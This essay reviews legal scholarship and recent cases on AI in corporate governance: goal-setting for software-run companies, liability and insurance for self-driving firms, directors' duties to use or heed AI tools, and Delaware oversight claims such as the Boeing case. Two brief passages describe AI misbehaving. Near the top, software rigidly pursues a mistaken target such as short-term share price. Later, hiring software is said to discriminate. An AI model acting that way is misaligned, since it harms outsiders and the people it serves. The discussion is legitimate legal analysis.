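A human board can work with a vague goal. German law requires the management board of a stock corporation to act in the "best interests of the company" and lets the board decide what those are. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that software which maximises a target needs more exact instructions. Somebody must decide in advance how much the share price matters, over what period, which other goals count, how to measure them and what to do when they conflict. The software pursues the target rigidly, even if the target is mistaken. They ask whether we would want a company run by such software to operate a nuclear power plant with the main aim of raising its share price in the short term.

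This is a problem of value alignment, or whether an AI system pursues the actual goals of the people it should serve. Newer AI systems make the problem look a little different. A founder could now tell an AI agent in ordinary words to act in the company's best interests, and it would probably interpret the instruction sensibly. But its training would shape that interpretation, and the company's shareholders would have had no say in the training.

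Armour and Eidenmüller say that setting goals is easier where the law gives companies a single financial target, such as shareholder value, than where companies must also serve workers and others. That is true if shareholders agree to be treated as investors who want money. If the company must follow their actual wishes, as Siebecker proposes, setting goals can be hard even when shareholders are the only group it serves.

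In a company with 100 shares, one investment fund might hold 60 and oppose a wage rise, while 40 people hold one share each and support it.

| Method of counting | For the wage rise | Against |
|---|---:|---:|
| By shares | 40 | 60 |
| By holders | 40 | 1 |

AI can report both results accurately, but someone must choose which one the board should follow. Companies normally count shares in formal votes, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so here, because the fund will pay 60% of the cost of the rise. But if the aim is to consider each shareholder's interests, it seems odd for one fund to outweigh 40 people.

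Counting holders also creates a loophole. The fund could split its shares among 60 small companies, making the count 60 to 40 against. Counting shares has a different problem, because the fund may be investing other people's savings. If the savers behind half of its shares favoured the wage rise, and the board counted those shares according to the savers' views, the result would be 70 to 30 in favour.

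None of these methods counts the workers who would receive the money, unless they own shares. More data would not settle which method is right, because the disagreement is about whose wishes should matter and how much. The choice of method also gives the chief executive another way to influence the result. If she opposes the wage rise, she can have the software report only the count by shares.

### Regulating a self-driving company

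Armour and Eidenmüller suggest addressing the software's goals when a company registers. The founders would declare that those goals fell within a range the law allowed, and the company would have to stay within that range or be wound up. Armour and Eidenmüller would not let officials decide case by case which companies were socially acceptable, because this would create uncertainty and discourage worthwhile investments.

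Software with acceptable goals can still act unlawfully, so Armour and Eidenmüller also consider who should pay. They favour strict liability, which would make the company pay for an algorithmic failure even if nobody had been careless. The company chooses the software and profits from it, and they think it can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If victims had to prove carelessness, many would get nothing, and courts would have to work out what reasonable care means for an algorithm. Under that rule, a careful taxi company would also have no reason to drive less, although more driving causes more accidents. Armour and Eidenmüller accept that strict liability would discourage some innovation.

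Strict liability does not help much if the company has only $50,000, so Armour and Eidenmüller would require self-driving companies to buy liability insurance. Insurers would charge safer companies less, which would reward safety without officials having to assess each algorithm. At first, though, insurers would have few past claims to go on, so their prices might not reflect the real risk. Armour and Eidenmüller prefer insurance to requiring the company to hold a large amount of its own capital, because that requirement would keep new businesses out and the money might be gone by the time an accident happened.

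Their main alternative is to make shareholders pay what the company cannot, in proportion to their holdings. In the taxi example, where $950,000 remains unpaid, a parent firm that owned every share would owe all of it, and an investor with a tenth of the shares would owe $95,000. This would give owners a strong reason to care about safety, but they could use chains of foreign companies to avoid liability. Insurance avoids this problem because a company could not register without it.

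All of this depends on what other countries do. Armour and Eidenmüller expect governments that want AI investment to compete by offering lax rules, at least in the short run. Some legal systems try to stop companies from choosing lenient laws by applying the law of the place where managers actually run the business. But a company without human managers can locate its management wherever it likes. Armour and Eidenmüller consider it naive to rely on governments to cooperate voluntarily. They have more hope for binding rules within the European Union and recommend that international bodies draft model laws.

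Competition threatens their rules on registration more than their rules on accidents. A country may be unable to control the goals of a company registered in the Cayman Islands, but it can bar that company's uninsured taxis from its roads. This works less well for a company that operates only online, such as one that trades securities, because it may have nothing in the country for the authorities to stop.

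### Public rules and directors' duties

Siebecker, by contrast, prefers fiduciary duties to new legislation. In 2019 he said he was not proposing a "legislative fix", and he argued that statutes quickly become stale when technology changes. Fiduciary duties are more flexible, because judges can apply them to tools that nobody had thought of when the law was made. Enriques and Zetzsche similarly worry that detailed rules could stop companies from experimenting before anyone knows what works.

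This is a good argument about companies with human directors, but it is much weaker for a self-driving taxi company, which has no director to owe the duty. Even human directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, so a pedestrian hit by a taxi cannot rely on those duties. She needs a law that protects her whether or not the shareholders care about her.

The two sides are closer on today's companies. Armour and Eidenmüller think directors cannot oversee their companies properly without understanding how those companies use data. They also argue that the business judgment rule should not limit directors' liability for poor oversight when mishandling of data harms outsiders, which is close to what Siebecker wants. In addition to relying on duties, he has questioned companies' broad rights of political speech.

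In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, discusses both the laws that society imposes on companies' use of AI and companies' internal governance of it. He points out that companies seeking profit have developed earlier technologies that could both improve lives and do massive harm, so he looks to that experience for policies that might help with AI.

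Enriques and Zetzsche quote a 2015 article in which Strine wrote that Delaware directors must make "the promotion of stockholder welfare their end", within the limits set by other laws. If he is right, workers, customers and pedestrians must rely mostly on those other laws for protection. Siebecker's reform would help the outsiders whom shareholders care about, but the rest would still depend on the kind of legislation he hoped to avoid.

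## Who answers when a board's AI is wrong or its warnings are ignored

Armour and Eidenmüller would make a company pay when its software breaks the law and hurts outsiders. Their proposal does not settle whether anyone inside the company should also be held responsible. Martin Petrin, a law professor at York University in Toronto, expects managers' personal liability to fade as AI takes over their work. Siebecker wants directors to be held responsible for more than they are now, including for choosing not to use certain tools.

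### When there are no managers left to sue

Petrin's *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2019) presents its forecast as a thought experiment. It divides managers' work into administration, such as scheduling and reporting, and judgment work, which requires creative, strategic or interpersonal skill. Commentators generally agree that AI can do administrative work but disagree about judgment work. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Petrin sides with those who think AI will do both. He finds it easier to imagine machines beating humans at everything than to believe that humans will always be better at something.

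Using surveys by two consulting firms, Petrin (2024) makes a rough estimate in *The Impact of AI and New Technologies on Corporate Governance and Regulation* that AI can or soon will handle over half of managers' work but only about a fifth of directors' work. The figure for directors is uncertain because he had to assume how much of their work on matters like compliance and risk calls for judgment. Still, the estimates suggest that AI would take over the jobs below the board first.

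Petrin eventually expects a "fused" board, a single system that reproduces what several human directors now contribute. He then expects this board to merge with the managers below it. A board's main job is to watch managers who might serve themselves, and he thinks properly programmed software would make that job much less important. Shareholders might still choose the system and replace it with one that took fewer risks. Enriques and Zetzsche's objection is especially serious here, because whoever programs the system could make it serve their own interests, and no separate board would exist to notice. Petrin acknowledges their contrary view in a footnote.

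While people and AI run companies together, courts will have to decide how closely managers must monitor the software and how much they may delegate to it. Once the people have gone, Petrin sees three possibilities:

1. Managers' liability disappears. He finds this plausible because successful suits against managers are already rare in many countries.
2. Shareholders sue the AI itself. For this to work, the AI would need legal personality and money of its own.
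3. The company and its shareholders sue whoever developed or sold the software, much as a buyer might sue the maker of a faulty machine.

He thinks the third is the most likely. Claimants would have to show that the software was deficient or fell short of standards set in advance. That would be fairly easy if the software failed to file the company's accounts, but much harder if it launched a product that nobody bought, because a reasonable decision can still fail. Courts would probably need something like a business judgment rule for software.

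### The accountability vacuum

In *Reconceiving Corporate Rights and Regulation in the AI Era* (2024), Siebecker worries about companies that still have human directors but leave important decisions to AI. In his summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he says AI systems are often "black boxes" whose reasoning even their users cannot follow. He calls the result an "accountability vacuum", in which outsiders cannot tell whether directors acted responsibly and a company may escape blame because no person intended the harm.

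Siebecker's main answer is that significant decisions must remain grounded in human judgment, especially in areas such as hiring and healthcare. He also wants companies to disclose how they use AI, what data it relies on and what safeguards they have, and to be subject to internal audits and outside oversight. In 2019 he avoided proposing legislation, but by 2024 he favoured regulation based on broad principles, with "sandboxes" in which companies could test new uses of AI under controlled conditions.

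Recent cases suggest that the vacuum is smaller than Siebecker feared, at least for companies. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, finds that courts look at how the company designed, supervised or used the AI, not at whether the AI itself did wrong. A tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for incorrect information from its website's chatbot. An American court indicated that a company selling hiring software might be liable for discrimination because employers had delegated hiring decisions to it. Petrin thinks real gaps are rare and arise mainly when nobody taking reasonable care could have foreseen the harm, or when an offence requires knowledge or intent that no person had.

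But when a company pays, its shareholders bear the cost, and they can recover it from the directors only by proving a breach of duty. Siebecker has a better case here, although directors were hard to sue even before AI.

### Two new standards

Siebecker's 2025 essay for Just Security and his 2026 article, *Quantum AI and the Future of Corporate Law*, propose two standards to replace the current ones. Despite the article's title, the standards depend little on quantum computers. These machines use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster than ordinary computers, and Siebecker expects them to help boards simulate complicated strategies once they are commercially practical. The products he names, such as IBM's Financial Crimes Insight for Alert Triage, are AI systems that companies can already buy.

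The "reasonable tech-enabled diligence" standard would replace gross negligence as the test of care and require directors to make reasonable use of available analytic tools. Siebecker says in his CLS Blue Sky Blog post that directors should sometimes have to show that they used such a tool, considered it or had a sound reason for declining it. "Proactive oversight" would also require them to engage with the output of their monitoring systems and respond to credible warnings.

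Courts would adjust both standards to a company's size and complexity, so a small private firm would not need the tools of a multinational. Siebecker also proposes safe harbours, which would protect directors from liability if they made good-faith efforts to understand the technology, sought expert advice, adopted reasonable monitoring systems and recorded their deliberations. The essay adds periodic audits of the tools to these steps.

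Siebecker supports the proposal with behavioural economics. Directors can be overconfident, discount unwelcome information and go along with the group, and he thinks software would make these habits harder to maintain. He also cites the scandals at Enron, WorldCom, Volkswagen and Boeing, where he says boards had access to critical information but did not engage with it. These examples support proactive oversight better than a duty to adopt new tools, because a board that ignores its engineers may also ignore its software.

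### Declining a tool and ignoring its alert

Suppose a Delaware banking company could buy software that screens payments for money laundering, at a price it can easily afford. Its board already receives a quarterly report from the head of compliance. Criminals launder money through the bank, regulators fine it, and shareholders sue the directors. The likely results depend on what the board did:

| What the board did | Delaware law now | Siebecker's standards |
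|---|---|---|
| Never discussed the software | Probably no liability | Probably a breach |
| Declined it for a recorded reason | Probably no liability | No breach if the reason was sound |
| Bought it but carelessly overlooked an important alert | Probably no liability | Probably a breach |
| Understood the alert and deliberately did nothing | Probably liable | Probably liable |

Under current law, the quarterly report protects the directors in the first two cases. The bank had a reporting system, so the directors did not utterly fail to set one up, and doing without a better one is not bad faith. Shareholders could instead allege a breach of the duty of care, but they would have to prove gross negligence. Delaware also lets companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for such breaches, and most large companies have one. Unless that rule changed too, directors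 could breach the new standard of diligence without paying damages.

A court applying Siebecker's standard would also have to decide what counts as a sound reason. Perhaps the board declined the software because a trial produced too many false alarms. Judges who examined that reason closely would be second-guessing the company's spending. But the duty would be easy to meet if they accepted any reason recorded in the minutes. They would also have to decide whether the software would have caught the criminals, which is hard to establish for a tool the bank never adopted.

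A recent suit against Boeing shows how much protection directors have in the last two cases. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of a Boeing plane in flight. Shareholders alleged that the directors and officers had ignored dozens of red flags, but the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in August 2026. According to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), the court held that the board had robust reporting and had exercised business judgment. *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Debevoise, lists three requirements for a red flag: it must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company, directors must consciously ignore it, and it must closely relate to the harm that followed.

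An alert about odd payments in 40 accounts might not meet the first requirement. An alert that the directors overlooked would not meet the second, though Siebecker would still expect them to have reviewed it.

His standard might not have changed the result for Boeing, though. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) notes that after two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the company overhauled its safety oversight and its board created an aerospace safety committee. If the board was as engaged as the court found, it would probably have satisfied proactive oversight too. The new standard would matter more for boards that have monitoring systems but pay them little attention.

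### From bad faith to carelessness

Siebecker is proposing a large change, as the overlooked alert shows. Missing the alert is careless, but shareholders must prove bad faith to establish a breach of the duty of loyalty.

If courts kept proactive oversight within the duty of loyalty, careless directors could owe damages that the company's charter could not excuse, which seems harsh. If courts moved it to the duty of care, the charter would usually excuse those damages, and the reform would have little force.

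Siebecker is not entirely clear about which change he wants. In the *Just Security* essay, he says courts should stop deferring to directors who fail to act on credible warnings. But he also says failing to follow up on significant alerts should "weigh heavily" when judges assess good faith. Under this milder version, shareholders would still have to prove bad faith, and the ignored alert would help them do it.

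Pierluigi Matera thinks the existing standard is adequate for AI. In his post for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he argues that AI changes the evidence of bad faith but not the need to prove it. If the bank's software misses the laundering altogether, the directors have no warning to ignore. Siebecker agrees that directors should not be liable merely because an AI failed to predict a harm.

However, directors may receive signs that the software itself is failing. For example, alerts might fall while whistleblowers complain and regulators ask questions. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera calls these signs "second-order red flags" and thinks continued inaction could help show bad faith. This approach would cover some of the boards that worry Siebecker without treating ordinary carelessness as disloyalty.

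### False alarms, hindsight and paperwork

Warnings are easier to recognize after a disaster. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a month, 100 of them criminal. Software that catches 90% of the criminal payments and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be right. Shareholders who sued would build their case on one of the 90 correct alerts. A judge who knew the outcome might struggle to imagine how that alert had looked among thousands of false ones.

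Siebecker replies that the law should not punish honest mistakes and that courts should consider context. He would expect directors to respond to significant, credible alerts, and he points out that modern tools rank information as well as collect it. Ranking helps because no board could read 10,000 alerts a month. But hindsight distorts judgments about which alerts were credible, and managers may control how the software ranks them.

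His safe harbours are a better protection against hindsight, because the court would look at what the board did before the disaster. But they also invite box-ticking. A board could buy a well-known product, commission an audit every year, keep excellent minutes and never let any of it affect a decision. Siebecker criticises courts for deferring to compliance systems that exist mainly on paper, and his safe harbours could lead them to do the same. He would require good faith to prevent this, but then a shareholder would again have to argue about whether the directors had acted in bad faith. Boards already have a reason to produce the paperwork. After the Boeing decision, Debevoise recommended creating a record at the time to show that directors had engaged with the risks reported to them.

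### Whose judgment is it?

In *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, Geneviève Helleringer and Florian Möslein (2025) reach a similar duty to use AI without asking courts to abandon the existing rules. They start from the requirement that directors be reasonably informed. As AI becomes cheaper, more accurate and more common, they expect directors to find it harder to justify not using it. They call this the "AI judgment rule". Directors could weigh the cost of more information against its value, but courts could review how they did so. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), for example, the Delaware Supreme Court found a breach because directors had prepared too little for a decision, regardless of its merits.

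Their evidence that AI gives directors better information is fairly weak. They cite a 189% rise in sales that Coca-Cola reported from data-driven marketing, which has little bearing on boardroom decisions. They are more convincing about the limits of the duty. Predictions work best when the future resembles a well-recorded past, so AI may help a bank estimate loan defaults but be much less useful in an unprecedented political crisis. They also cite studies in which people tended to rely fully on AI advice, especially about numbers.

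Petrin likewise thinks failing to use AI might breach the duty of care, but probably only once its use is commonplace and clearly improves results. He warns that relying on AI is also risky, because the provisions that protect directors who rely on experts do not cover AI tools.

Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, asks what it would mean for directors to "own" a decision that AI had shaped. In *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (2024), she imagines a board using AI to predict how investors will value the company when it goes public. The prediction might depend on the company's credit rating, but also on the chief executive's looks or the number of coffee shops near the stock exchange. Directors could ask a human expert why these factors mattered, and German courts require them to check that an outside expert's opinion is plausible. A black-box system may give them nothing to check. Newer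 systems can answer questions fluently, but their answers may not give the real reason for the prediction.

Langenbucher (2024), in *Ownership and Trust*, does not rule out boards using black boxes, and gives the example of a drug company deciding whether to invest in research based on protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. The board needs to know how reliable the predictions are, what testing them would cost and what the company would lose if they were wrong, but not how AlphaFold made them.

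She proposes that courts review a decision more closely the more the board relied on outside help and the less discretion the law gave it. Boards have little discretion over compliance, so a board that relied heavily on AI for compliance decisions would face the closest review. But compliance is also where Siebecker most wants boards to use AI, so directors could face questions if they declined to use it and stricter questions if they depended on it.

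Siebecker's 2024 warnings can fit with a duty to use AI, although the two seem to conflict. AI can warn a board about suspicious payments while the directors decide what to do, and Siebecker says that technology should discipline a board's judgment without replacing it. But if directors must justify rejecting the software's advice and can follow it without explanation, following it will usually be safer. They would still formally make the decisions, but in practice they would defer to the software on many of them. The law could reduce this pressure by judging directors in both cases on whether they examined the advice and thought for themselves. The audits Siebecker proposed in 2024 would also help, because directors need some idea of how often the software is wrong.

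*Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier* (2026) offers some support for this approach. In that case, the Federal Court of Australia said that AI may help directors understand their papers but "cannot displace judgment". It warned against substituting AI summaries for careful reading and said that boards should adopt formal policies on AI. Petrin thinks this may be the first decision to comment directly on directors' use of AI, but notes that the remarks were not part of the ruling.

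### The law by late 2026

No court or legislature appears to have adopted Siebecker's standards by late 2026. In May, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) reported in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk. In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still described Delaware's oversight test much as *Stone v. Ritter* had in 2006.

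Oversight claims have some chance of success. In a case that the law firm Akin Gump (2026) reported in February, the Court of Chancery held that failing to respond in good faith to clear warnings of workplace sexual misconduct could support such a claim. The first full trial of an oversight claim, over the listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, ended in March. Testimony raised doubts about the company's reporting system, but Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable.

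The Boeing decision came five months later. According to *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, an analysis on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the court took a narrower view of Caremark claims than other recent cases had. If that reading is right, Delaware is moving away from the standard Siebecker proposes.
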